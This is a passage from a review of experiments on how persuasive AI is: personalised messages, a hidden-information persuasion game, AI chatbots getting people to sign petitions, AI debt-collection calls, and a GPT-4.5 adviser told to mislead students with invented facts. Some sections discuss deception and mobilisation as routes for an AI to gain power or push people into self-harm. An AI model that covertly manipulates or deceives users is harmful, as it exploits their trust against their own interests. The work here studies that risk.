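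If we pick one person at random from each group, then in 32.8% of pairs (0.547 × 0.60) only the person who debated GPT-4 agrees, and in 18.1% (0.40 × 0.453) only the person who debated a human does. The other 49% are ties. GPT-4 is ahead in 64.4% of the pairs that aren't ties (32.8 ÷ (32.8 + 18.1)), but in only about a third of all pairs.

Neither number therefore means that GPT-4 was 64% or 81% more persuasive. In a simpler analysis, the researchers found that GPT-4 with data shifted ratings by 0.36 points more than a human did, which is 9% of the scale's range. Part of that gap arose because participants in the other three groups moved slightly, on average, towards the side they had been told to argue. Writing arguments for one side for ten minutes probably makes people harder to persuade of the other, so the results may not apply to someone who is only listening.

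### Whether the data made the difference

Testing whether the personal data helped requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it, because GPT-4 differs from human debaters in many other ways. The original paper reported this difference as significant, with a P value of 0.04. *Author Correction*, published by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues in September 2026, reported that this result came from a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07.

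The experiment leaves open whether the personal data helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all. GPT-4 beat people when it had the data, but it also had an estimated lead without it, though that lead was too uncertain to rule out chance. The corrected interval runs from a slight loss to more than double the odds. The correction also advises caution about crediting GPT-4's advantage to personalisation.

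The transcripts are inconclusive. GPT-4's style was almost the same with and without the six facts about its opponent, and Salvi and colleagues suspected that the facts changed which issues it raised. The same facts didn't make human debaters measurably more persuasive, though the debaters had only a few minutes to read them and work them into an argument.

### Tailored messages against generic ones

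Other experiments have compared personalised AI messages with generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues. Some participants read a message tailored to one to nine of their own attributes. Others read a message tailored to the wrong attributes, or the best message GPT-4 could write without a profile. The figures are percentage-point changes relative to a control group.

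| Issue | Correct profile | No profile | Wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did no better than the generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Giving GPT-4 more attributes didn't help either. Each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

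Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three possible reasons. The best arguments for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may have known a group's typical view and written to the stereotype, which puts off the many members who don't fit it. Hackenburg and Margetts later agreed with two critics, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), that one model and one style of prompt can't show that AI personalisation doesn't work.

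The 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used much more informative data. In the simplest version, the prompt included the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. Other versions added nine more items, including party, political knowledge and trust in AI, and used them in fine-tuning or in choosing between candidate replies. Across these methods, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The gain is probably real but only about a twentieth of the average persuasive effect in those experiments.

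Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Tailored Truths* (2025) gave its AI debaters demographic data and ten-question personality test results, and a later review counts it among the studies that found no benefit. However, it had only 33 participants, so it could easily have missed a benefit.

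### Personalised requests for money

Donations might respond differently from political opinions, since a charity can appeal to identity and emotion. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed each participant a page with six short posts from six cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to the opposite profile. Participants divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

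In the first experiment, with 658 Americans, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, each personalised post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a mismatched one. Personalisation increased the average amount received by about a quarter of a cent per post.

Caffier and colleagues think personalisation worked better in the second experiment because they had recruited new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves. That can't explain any improvement in GPT-4.5's posts, which the researchers reused from the first experiment. The donation figures combine human and AI posts, and participants in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). The study is weak evidence that GPT-4.5 made good use of the profiles.

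The evidence that a wrong profile does harm is stronger. Participants rated GPT-4.5's mismatched posts at 4.55, and in the first experiment mismatched posts also raised less money than personalised ones. A campaign with unreliable data about its audience might do better not to use it.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

A single message or debate gives a model little time to use what it knows about someone. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept no information between sessions, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long survey about the participant's life and personality.

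Participants noticed the personalisation, but at first it made them less willing to take the chatbot's advice. After the first session, reported willingness was 0.35 standard deviations lower with the memory chatbot and 0.41 lower with the survey chatbot. One explanation the researchers offer is that people find it intrusive when a chatbot they have just met already knows things about them. That doesn't fit the memory group, whose chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on in that session. The researchers acknowledge that its instructions on how to personalise may have caused the difference.

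Over five days, familiarity with the chatbot mattered more than personal data. People in all three groups became more willing to take advice with repeated use. Willingness rose faster in the survey group, which had closed about half its gap by the fifth day on the fitted trend. People also came to feel closer to the chatbot and to think it more competent, at about the same rate whether or not it was personalised.

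Remembering what people say may also lead them to say more. The number of personal details in participants' messages grew faster with the chatbot that remembered those details than with the one that forgot them, although the average difference over the whole study was not quite significant. But the chatbots had no position to promote, so the study measured openness to advice in general, not persuasion towards a chosen goal.

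### Why the studies disagree

Personalisation can help only if different people respond best to different messages. The most it can add is

gain = average effect of each listener's best message − average effect of the best single message for everyone

Suppose half of all listeners care mainly about cost and half about fairness. An argument about cost moves the first group 10 points and the second 6, and an argument about fairness does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument moves listeners 8 points on average. A persuader who always knew which group a listener belonged to would achieve 10, a gain of 2 points. With a profile that identifies the right group 60% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, a gain of only 0.4. If the persuader guesses wrong more often than right, it does worse than with no profile. If the argument about cost works better on everyone, the persuader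 gains nothing from knowing a listener's group.

The type of data therefore matters. Age and gender are rough guides to what will persuade someone, and personality or values might be better ones. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's psychological profiles. These messages influenced people more than generic ones did, including how much they were willing to pay or donate. A campaign might not need to ask for such data, because software can infer personality from the text a person reads, as Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) point out in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*.

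But poor data can't be the whole explanation, because participants' own written reasons for their opinions hardly helped in the 2025 political experiments, and little data could be more relevant. The likelier explanation for that result is that much the same arguments work on most people. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research on political messages that supports this.

The task also affects the result. In a conversation, listeners reveal their objections as they go, so a model without a profile soon gets some of the information a profile would have provided. A model that can make 20 or 30 claims can also cover most of the points that might matter to someone, without having to identify the right one. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Choosing the right argument should matter more when there is room for only one, which could be why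 their estimate of the gain is larger.

The choice of comparison group can reverse the conclusion. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages with a correct profile did 1.7 points better than messages with a wrong one and 1.4 points worse than messages with none. A researcher who compared them only with the wrong-profile messages would have seen a hint that personalisation works. When a personalised AI is compared with a human, the result also includes any advantages the AI has apart from personalisation. The outcome measured can matter too. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

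Finally, some of the disagreement may be noise. A standard conversion multiplies the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by 0.55 to give a rough effect in standard deviations. Salvi and colleagues' corrected estimate becomes 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 0.43-point gain in the 2025 political experiments is about 0.02, which is inside that interval. The larger experiments are much more precise, so the best current estimate for political opinions is that a profile helps slightly. There is little evidence that personal data makes AI much more persuasive.

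### A game that rewards finding out

In most political arguments, a good generic case works almost as well as a tailored one, so experiments with such arguments can't show whether a model can read people. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed a game called MindGames in which generic arguments nearly always fail. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The persuader knows all nine relevant facts about the proposals, but the target knows only five. The persuader can reveal facts but can't invent them.

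In one of their examples, the proposals concern AI policy, and the target wants language models to be safer, faster to develop and more trusted by the public. Each improvement is worth 1 point to the target and each deterioration costs 1. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. With simple values for the facts that the target already knows, the game looks like this, with the hidden facts in italics:

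| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at the start | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | *+1* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | *+1* | *+1* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | *−1* | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C. To win, the persuader has to reveal that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. If the persuader mentions only A's advantage, A and C tie at 1 point, and the target keeps its earlier choice in a tie. A persuader who reveals everything also loses, because the target then learns that B is better than A.

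If the target disliked fast development, the same two facts would be the wrong ones, so the persuader has to know what the target values and already knows. The persuader can see both on the screen in the *revealed* version of the game but has to ask about them in the *hidden* version.

The target in the original game is a simple program. It gives information only when asked, answers truthfully, accepts whatever the persuader reveals, and always chooses the proposal with the highest score. Charm and rhetoric have no effect on it. The language model GPT-4o only sorts the persuader's messages into questions and disclosures so that the program can give a scripted answer.

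A persuader could also win by luck. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two ruin the persuader's chances and five make no difference. If the persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then disclosing both useful ones. Their product is highest at six disclosures, at 0.221 × 0.340, or about 7.5%. The researchers used a slightly stricter standard of 10% for the games against the program.

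### Six per cent and sixty-five per cent

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, with 124 people who had played about 400 games in the earlier study. o3 played 200 games in each version. In the hidden version, o3 won 6% of the time, no better than chance, and people won 29%. In the revealed version, o3 won 65% and people won 22%.

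The model was thus much better than people at working out what to say when it was told what the target valued and knew, but much worse when it had to find this out. An earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, showed the same pattern, winning 78% of revealed games but not reliably beating chance in hidden ones.

In the hidden version, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values 4.7 times per game, compared with 6.1 times for people. But it also revealed 5.3 facts per game, while people revealed 2.5. In one game reproduced in the paper, o3 opened by praising its proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust, but the target's values counted against both. o3 didn't ask about those values until three messages later, after it had revealed several facts that it couldn't take back. It then tried to save its argument by claiming that one effect was far larger than the others, which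 the program couldn't take into account.

People weren't experts either. They lost 71% of hidden games, and many never won, though a few won every game. They did no better when the target's values were on the screen, which suggests that many had trouble with the arithmetic as well as the questions. As a group, they still clearly beat chance in the version that o3 couldn't play.

### When the target is a person

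Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people. In the second experiment, the targets received a set of values to follow and a bonus for choosing well. In the third, they acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Hidden: people | Hidden: o3 | Revealed: people | Revealed: o3 |
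|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against people, o3 had the higher success rate in every comparison, but only its leads in the revealed versions were statistically significant. It no longer failed in the hidden version, even though it hadn't started asking better questions. It asked only 0.4 per game in the hidden version of the second experiment, and it still revealed more facts than human persuaders did.

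Human targets made the task easier in several ways. They volunteered information, for instance by asking which option was best for the environment, and they could break a tie in the persuader's favour, while the program always stuck with its earlier choice. But when the researchers fed the program the facts from the second experiment's hidden games, o3 and the human persuaders would each have won only 2% of them, so most of the successes came from something the program ignores. In one conversation, o3 seems to have tried to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

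In the second experiment, the targets never made a choice that was worse for their assigned values than the program's would have been, and in 19% of games they made a better one, so they weren't simply making mistakes. Some games contained an option that suited both sides, and people were more willing than the program to settle on it.

The third experiment is the closest to ordinary persuasion and also the least reliable. The researchers excluded games in which the target's first choice didn't match the values estimated from the survey, which removed more than half the games. The 94% is 17 wins in the 18 remaining games. When they put the excluded games back, o3 still significantly outperformed people in the revealed version, but its gain from being shown the target's values was no longer significant.

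### What the failure against the program shows

Moore and colleagues interpret the results as a difference in how people and o3 understand minds. On their account, people can treat beliefs and desires as causes and plan what to say to change them, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive moves. These moves work on most people but not on a target that responds only to the right facts. This fits the earlier evidence that an AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of relevant material.

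They also caution that the scores don't prove this. o3 may have planned badly over several turns or lost track of what the target knew. It may also have handled an unnatural partner poorly, since most conversations in its training data are between people who cooperate. The classifier that sorted its messages made some errors. Beating chance in the hidden version also doesn't prove that a player has planning theory of mind, because a simple rule of thumb might be enough to beat it.

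The rule "ask first, then reveal" would probably help a great deal in this game, and o3 could surely have stated it if asked for advice on persuasion. This looks like another case of a model failing to apply something it knows. If so, a prompt or a little further training might fix much of the problem. o3 is also well behind current models, and nothing in the design suggests that the limit is permanent. o3's 6% would be a poor guess at how a model from late 2026 would play.

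### Being told and finding out

To benefit from information about its listener, a persuader must be able to get it and use it to work out what to say. Personalisation experiments test only the second ability, because the researchers supply the profile. In MindGames, o3 was much better at this than people, whereas in political conversations a profile added less than half a point. The results differ mainly because the information is more useful in MindGames, where the target's values determine which two facts will win the game. Knowing that a voter is 52 and has a degree does little to predict which argument for a housing policy she will accept.

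Learning about a listener matters most when the listener has a reason to withhold information. The participants in these experiments mostly cooperated, and o3 could persuade them while asking almost nothing. Questions can waste a turn when the listener is willing and time is limited, as seems to have happened with the deep-canvassing prompt.

People who use a chatbot every day may also tell it, without being asked, most of what it needs to know to persuade them. They mention their jobs, marriages and worries, and a company can store all of it, so the chatbot's position is more like the revealed version of the game than the hidden one. Someone who hides what they want and has something to lose by being persuaded is closer to the program that o3 could beat only 6% of the time.

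## From a changed opinion to an action

An AI system that changed opinions but not behaviour would gain little power, because votes, money and access depend on what people do. Most experiments so far asked people to rate their views. Two large experiments from 2025 and 2026 found no sign that the conversations that change views most also have the biggest effect on behaviour, so these ratings may not show which conversations affect behaviour most.

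### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether a chatbot could get people to sign real petitions. They ran two experiments and collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The second, in March 2026, had 9,950 and included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

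Each participant rated their support for one of eight petitions and for the organisation behind it. In one petition, the Electoral Reform Society asked for seats in parliament to match how people vote. Others concerned facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. About four-fifths of participants then discussed the petition with an AI instructed to get them to sign it without revealing that aim. The rest chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. The conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes.

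Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition through a pop-up form. To sign, they had to enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and press the button. Participants could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers replaced two of the petitions and most of the prompts between the experiments, so the larger second figure isn't good evidence that AI became more persuasive in those six months.

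The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate any part of it to the organisation. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave 8p more on average. They were also 11.3 points more likely to leave money with the organisation when they could switch it to another charity. Participants could also earn money for the organisation by clicking a button up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The AI added 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. In the second experiment, the AI made people 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the organisation. These amounts are well below the 21p that an AI raised from £1 bonuses in the contest with professional canvassers, but that AI was asking for money, while these were instructed to ask for a signature.

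Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other randomised experiments on petition signing. The AI's effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though results varied widely between studies. It is harder to know how much of the effect came from the AI's skill, because neither experiment had a group in which the chatbot only asked people to sign. A bare request might have produced a good part of the 19.7 points.

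### Effects on opinions and effects on signing

In the second experiment, the conversations raised stated support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations, which would be just under 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. The effect on signing was more than twice as large in standard deviations. The share who signed rose by 0.197, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't be more than 0.5, so the increase was at least 0.197 ÷ 0.5, or 0.39 standard deviations.

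The researchers then asked whether the AI persuaders that were best at changing opinions were also best at getting signatures. The first experiment had 15 persuasive conditions (five models, each with three types of prompt), and the second compared eight strategies. They estimated each condition's average effect on support and on signing. Across conditions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

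A correlation over so few points is very imprecise. The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation *r* over *n* points is to convert it to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)]

which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3). For the 15 conditions, *z* is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.29, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.52 to 0.62. Converted back into correlations, that is −0.47 to 0.55. For the eight strategies, the interval is −0.60 to 0.79. Pooling the experiments gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. These results make it unlikely that effects on opinion closely track effects on action, but they leave room for a moderate relationship.

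Random error in the estimated effects also pulls a correlation towards zero. Each condition in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so the standard error of its signing rate could be up to 2.4 percentage points. If the true effects differed by only a few points, much of the ranking would be due to chance. This is less of a problem in the second experiment, which had about 1,000 people per strategy. The test statistic for differences between the strategies was 22.4, compared with about 7 expected from chance alone, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the variation in estimated signing effects came from real differences between the strategies.

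The evidence about learning is stronger. After the conversation, participants rated how much new information they had learned. In the first experiment, conditions where participants reported learning more had larger effects on support for the petition, with a correlation of 0.87 (interval roughly 0.65 to 0.96). The correlation between learning and the effect on signing was −0.15 (roughly −0.61 to 0.39). The second experiment gave nearly identical correlations, 0.85 and −0.16. Fifteen data points were therefore enough to detect a strong relationship, and the relationship with signing was clearly weaker.

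The random assignment of prompts supports the same conclusion. Telling the models to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations in the first experiment, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. But the two kinds of prompt had almost the same effect on signing, at 12 and 13 points.

Opinions and actions may still be related. On average, the persuasive conversations increased both support and signing relative to a neutral chat, and the correlations only compare these conversations with each other. The correlations also use group averages, so within a group, the people whose support rose may well have been the ones who signed. The results mainly cast doubt on using opinion ratings to decide which model, prompt or persuader would be best at changing behaviour. The advantage of fact-heavy conversations, for example, may not extend to getting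 people to act.

### Eight strategies for getting a signature

The second experiment tested what does get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote prompts for seven strategies from research on human persuasion, plus an eighth that described all seven and let the model use any or none.

| Strategy | What the AI tries to do | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
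| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention, then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
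| Information on impact | Give evidence that individual actions have measurable results | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Give facts and expert findings about the cause | 16.2 |

The overall average implies that the four middle strategies each had an effect of about 19 points. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst way to get signatures, though it still worked well. The choice of strategy mattered much more for opinions than for signatures, with effects on opinions ranging from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

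The combined prompt, which let the model choose among strategies, did best here, whereas a similar prompt did slightly worse than an instruction to use facts in the 2025 political experiments. But its lead over the best single strategy was only 2.5 points and could easily be chance, since with about 1,000 people in each group the standard error of that difference is around 2 points. Its 7.5-point lead over information about the issue is much less likely to be chance, even though comparing the highest of eight results with the lowest exaggerates the gap.

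These results are somewhat better for Hinton's argument than the ones on opinions. Textbooks on influence describe techniques like asking for a pledge, or for a plan with a time and place, and participants' ratings suggest that the models carried out each technique recognisably. In Google DeepMind's experiments, telling a model to use guilt, fear or false urgency made no detectable difference to how many people signed a petition. Techniques that help people act on an intention may work better than pressure. But the seven other strategies beat information about the issue by an average of only about 4 points out of 20. Most of the effect occurred whichever strategy the researchers chose, and the prompt had told the models what the strategies were.

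### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

Political scientists distinguish winning over people who disagree (persuasion) from getting people who already agree to act (mobilisation). Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI did both, but its effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not strongly supported the petition beforehand, and its effects on behaviour among those who had (above 5 on a seven-point scale).

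Suppose 100 people support a petition and another 100 don't. After a neutral chat, 40 supporters and 5 of the others sign. After a persuasive chat, 70 supporters and 10 of the others sign. The share who sign is 17.5 points higher after the persuasive chat, but 30 of the 35 extra signatures come from people who already supported the petition. Their support ratings may not have changed, while the other group's ratings may have risen without producing many signatures.

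The researchers checked whether this pattern arose because people who start near the top of a scale have little room to rise, and concluded that this wasn't the explanation. The split between supporters and others would also account for the missing correlation. Facts about an issue persuade the unconvinced, who seldom go on to sign, while a plan or a pledge works on sympathisers who had never got round to signing.

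Mobilising existing sympathisers can help anyone seeking power. A campaign with many passive sympathisers could gain donations, volunteers or votes without changing anyone's mind, and an experiment that measured only opinions would miss this. But the campaign can't mobilise more sympathisers than it has. An AI that wanted something few people favour would have to change people's minds before it could mobilise them, and the signing experiments are weak evidence that it could.

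### Acting against one's own interest

Signing a petition one agrees with takes a minute and brings some unwanted email. Gaining serious power through persuasion would require getting people to give up much more, and some researchers doubt that AI will be unusually good at this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real-world tasks are like chess, where computers far surpass people. They think that in many areas, including forecasting and persuasion, chance causes errors that no amount of skill can remove, and trained people already make few errors beyond these. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

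The prediction is only about how AI compares with trained people when the listener has a reason to refuse, so AI could still be persuasive. The limit presumably comes from that reason, because even a perfect argument for a request will usually fail if the request is bad enough for the listener.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress in AI, disputes the assumption that the limit lies at the human level in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that human ability varies enormously and that record holders keep losing their records. Someone who had only known their native village could not have predicted a persuader like Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan, so the group sees no reason to think that the best persuaders we have seen are the best possible. This is a good objection to placing the limit exactly there, but it doesn't show that there is much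 room above the human level for the task in the prediction, which is persuading people to act against their own interest. Jobs and Reagan are odd examples of that task, since buying a phone or voting for a president isn't usually against one's interest.

The essay *ai is not normal technology* (2026) goes further and argues that events are already falsifying the prediction. It cites the experiment in which GPT-4 with personal data out-argued human debaters, along with cases in which people died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots and one in which a man tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Participants in the experiment gave up nothing by changing their rating. The other cases involve grave harm, but in each the chatbot's contribution is hard to separate from everything else in the person's life. They also lack the comparison with a human persuader that the prediction requires.

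Signing petitions and donating small bonuses don't test the prediction well either. Most of the extra signatures came from people who wanted the petition to succeed, so signing served their aims. Giving away 8p of a bonus is a real but tiny cost, and people had received the money only minutes earlier. The contest with canvassers comes closer to testing the prediction, because the AI beat trained humans, but it also involved sums of less than £1.

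Acting "against their own self-interest" could also mean two different things. A person who knowingly gives away their savings acts against their interest, and so does a victim of fraud who believes they are making an investment. If the second kind counts, there is already some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, participants lost money by choosing wrong answers, and Claude talked them into more wrong answers than paid humans did, though only a quiz bonus was at stake and those humans weren't trained persuaders. Deception still seems a more likely way for an AI to get people to harm themselves than persuading them to do so knowingly, because it removes their reason to refuse.

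### Calls to late borrowers

One large field experiment did involve people's own money. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender that used both people and AI to phone borrowers who had missed a payment. The average overdue amount was 1,128 yuan, or about $160. Repaying may be in a borrower's interest, since late fees accrue and a default damages their credit record, but it costs them money and many would clearly rather not do it.

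The AI, which the company introduced in 2018, spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted the borrower's answers into seven categories and replied from a script. The data run from 2021 to 2023. Because the AI was not a modern language model, the results don't show how well a current model would do, but they are useful for showing what human callers had that a machine reading out the relevant facts lacked.

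Each month, the company set aside a random tenth of its larger debts from borrowers who were late for the second time. AI called half of these borrowers from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and people took over on the sixth. People called the other half throughout. Choi and colleagues measured repayments as a share of the overdue amount, slightly discounting later payments.

| Days after the due date | Shortfall when AI called first (pp) |
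|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 0.7 |

By the fifth day, human callers had collected about half of the money and the AI about 38%. When human callers took over from the AI, they recovered most, but not all, of the difference.

A second comparison covered longer exposure to the AI. The company permanently assigned the AI nearly all debts with 300 yuan or less outstanding, while human callers took over slightly larger ones by the sixth day. Borrowers just below and just above that line should be nearly identical, so a sudden difference in repayment at 300 yuan is probably due to the callers. The AI's shortfall reached about 9 points after a month and was still around 5 points after a year. It was larger among borrowers with poor credit scores. This may be because a reliable borrower who forgot to pay needs only a reminder, while someone short of money needs persuading.

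Human callers phoned more often, and before April 2022 they were more likely to call a borrower's parents or colleagues, which adds social pressure. Neither difference fully explains their lead over the AI. On the second day, when calls to relatives and colleagues were rare, the AI was already 9 points behind. The researchers attribute fewer than 2 of those points to the longer gaps between its calls.

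Borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human caller. But in the first call that each borrower answered, the AI was 21 percentage points less likely to obtain a promise to repay, and borrowers were 18 points less likely to pay that day. Borrowers who made a promise to a person were 20 points more likely to pay by the end of the day than those who made one to the AI, even though the company gave people an extra day to keep a promise to a human caller. Among borrowers who made no promise, the gap in same-day payment between human and AI callers was only 6 points.

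Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine. If they are right, a better script would not remove the AI's whole disadvantage, because a human debt collector's influence depends partly on borrowers being embarrassed to let a person down. An AI can't gain that influence by reading about embarrassment. But borrowers who promise a person may differ from those who promise a machine. The AI also handled conversations poorly, and its calls were about half a minute shorter after adjusting for the time of day. The experiment can't separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of poor conversation.

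An older experiment that Choi and colleagues describe comes closer to separating them. AI callers sold an attractive loan renewal as well as proficient human callers did, but their success rate fell by 80% when they began by disclosing that they were AI. A current model with a natural voice might therefore do much better at debt collection if borrowers took it for a person. Running the same calls with and without disclosure would show how much of the human advantage remained.

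Borrowers whom the AI had called were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments. Calls made by inexperienced staff or at weekends collected less at first but did no lasting damage. Those calls were still far more effective than the AI's, so a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done the same harm.

### Advice from an assistant that is always wrong

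A persuader who wants more than one favour has to keep the listener's trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people stop following an AI that misleads them. In the first three experiments, American psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to invent false information. After each discussion, they could change their answer.

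The AI built a track record over the first four discussions by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question, it always argued against the student's answer. The table shows how often students switched to the AI's answer on that question. "Feedback" means students learned the correct answer after every discussion.

| Fifth question | Feedback | AI always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
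|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the student had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| One the student had right and was sure about | No | 38% | – | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from a third experiment with 420 students, which assigned feedback at random. It also included groups who received a one-line hint instead of a discussion.

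Some students would have switched by chance. The researchers estimated this probability as (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, where *c* is a student's confidence in their first answer, from 0 to 1. For the unsure students, *c* was about 0.2, which gives 40%. After the AI had been wrong four times in a row, 61% of them followed it, about 21 points above chance. In the third experiment, students were 95% confident in a correct answer, so chance would account for only 2.5%. The AI still persuaded about a fifth of them to switch when they had been told about its four errors, and about half when they had not.

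Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference, which the study's design helps to explain. Students had chosen their first four answers with high confidence but were wrong on half of them, so the always-right and always-wrong AIs each agreed with them half the time. The first agreed with their correct answers and the second with their mistakes, but a student who felt equally sure of every answer had no way to tell the two apart. Real users may get more clues, as Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did when Claude disputed correct answers they were sure of.

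Trust in the AI was high from the first discussion and mainly fell when feedback exposed errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out suspicious and to trust the AI more as it proved itself. Conversation persuaded people more often than the one-line hint did (42% against 17%). In a fourth experiment, students with feedback followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

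The debt collection results seem to conflict with this, since borrowers responded much better to people than to AI callers. That may be partly because the AI callers used older technology, but the requests were also different. A student deciding between two answers wants information, and may reasonably expect an AI to have it. A borrower already knows about the debt, so the caller has to make them feel obliged to pay. People could readily believe an AI while feeling little obligation to do what it asks.

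The students earned course credit however they answered, so the experiments measured whether they relied on advice, not whether they would accept a loss to follow it. The results are still relevant to decisions where people have something to lose, because an AI that harms people by misleading them can continue only until they find out. Feedback didn't protect everyone, but it cut the always-wrong AI's success rate from 48% to 21% on questions that students were sure about. Outside a laboratory, feedback may arrive late or not at all. Someone who moves their pension on an AI's advice may not learn for years whether the advice was bad, and even then may not know whether the AI was mistaken or misled them deliberately. In the experiments, students who had met the always-wrong AI and seen the correct answers rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

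## How much persuasion happens outside experiments

A message can change a population's views only if people receive it and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller and apply it to AI. In its simplest form,

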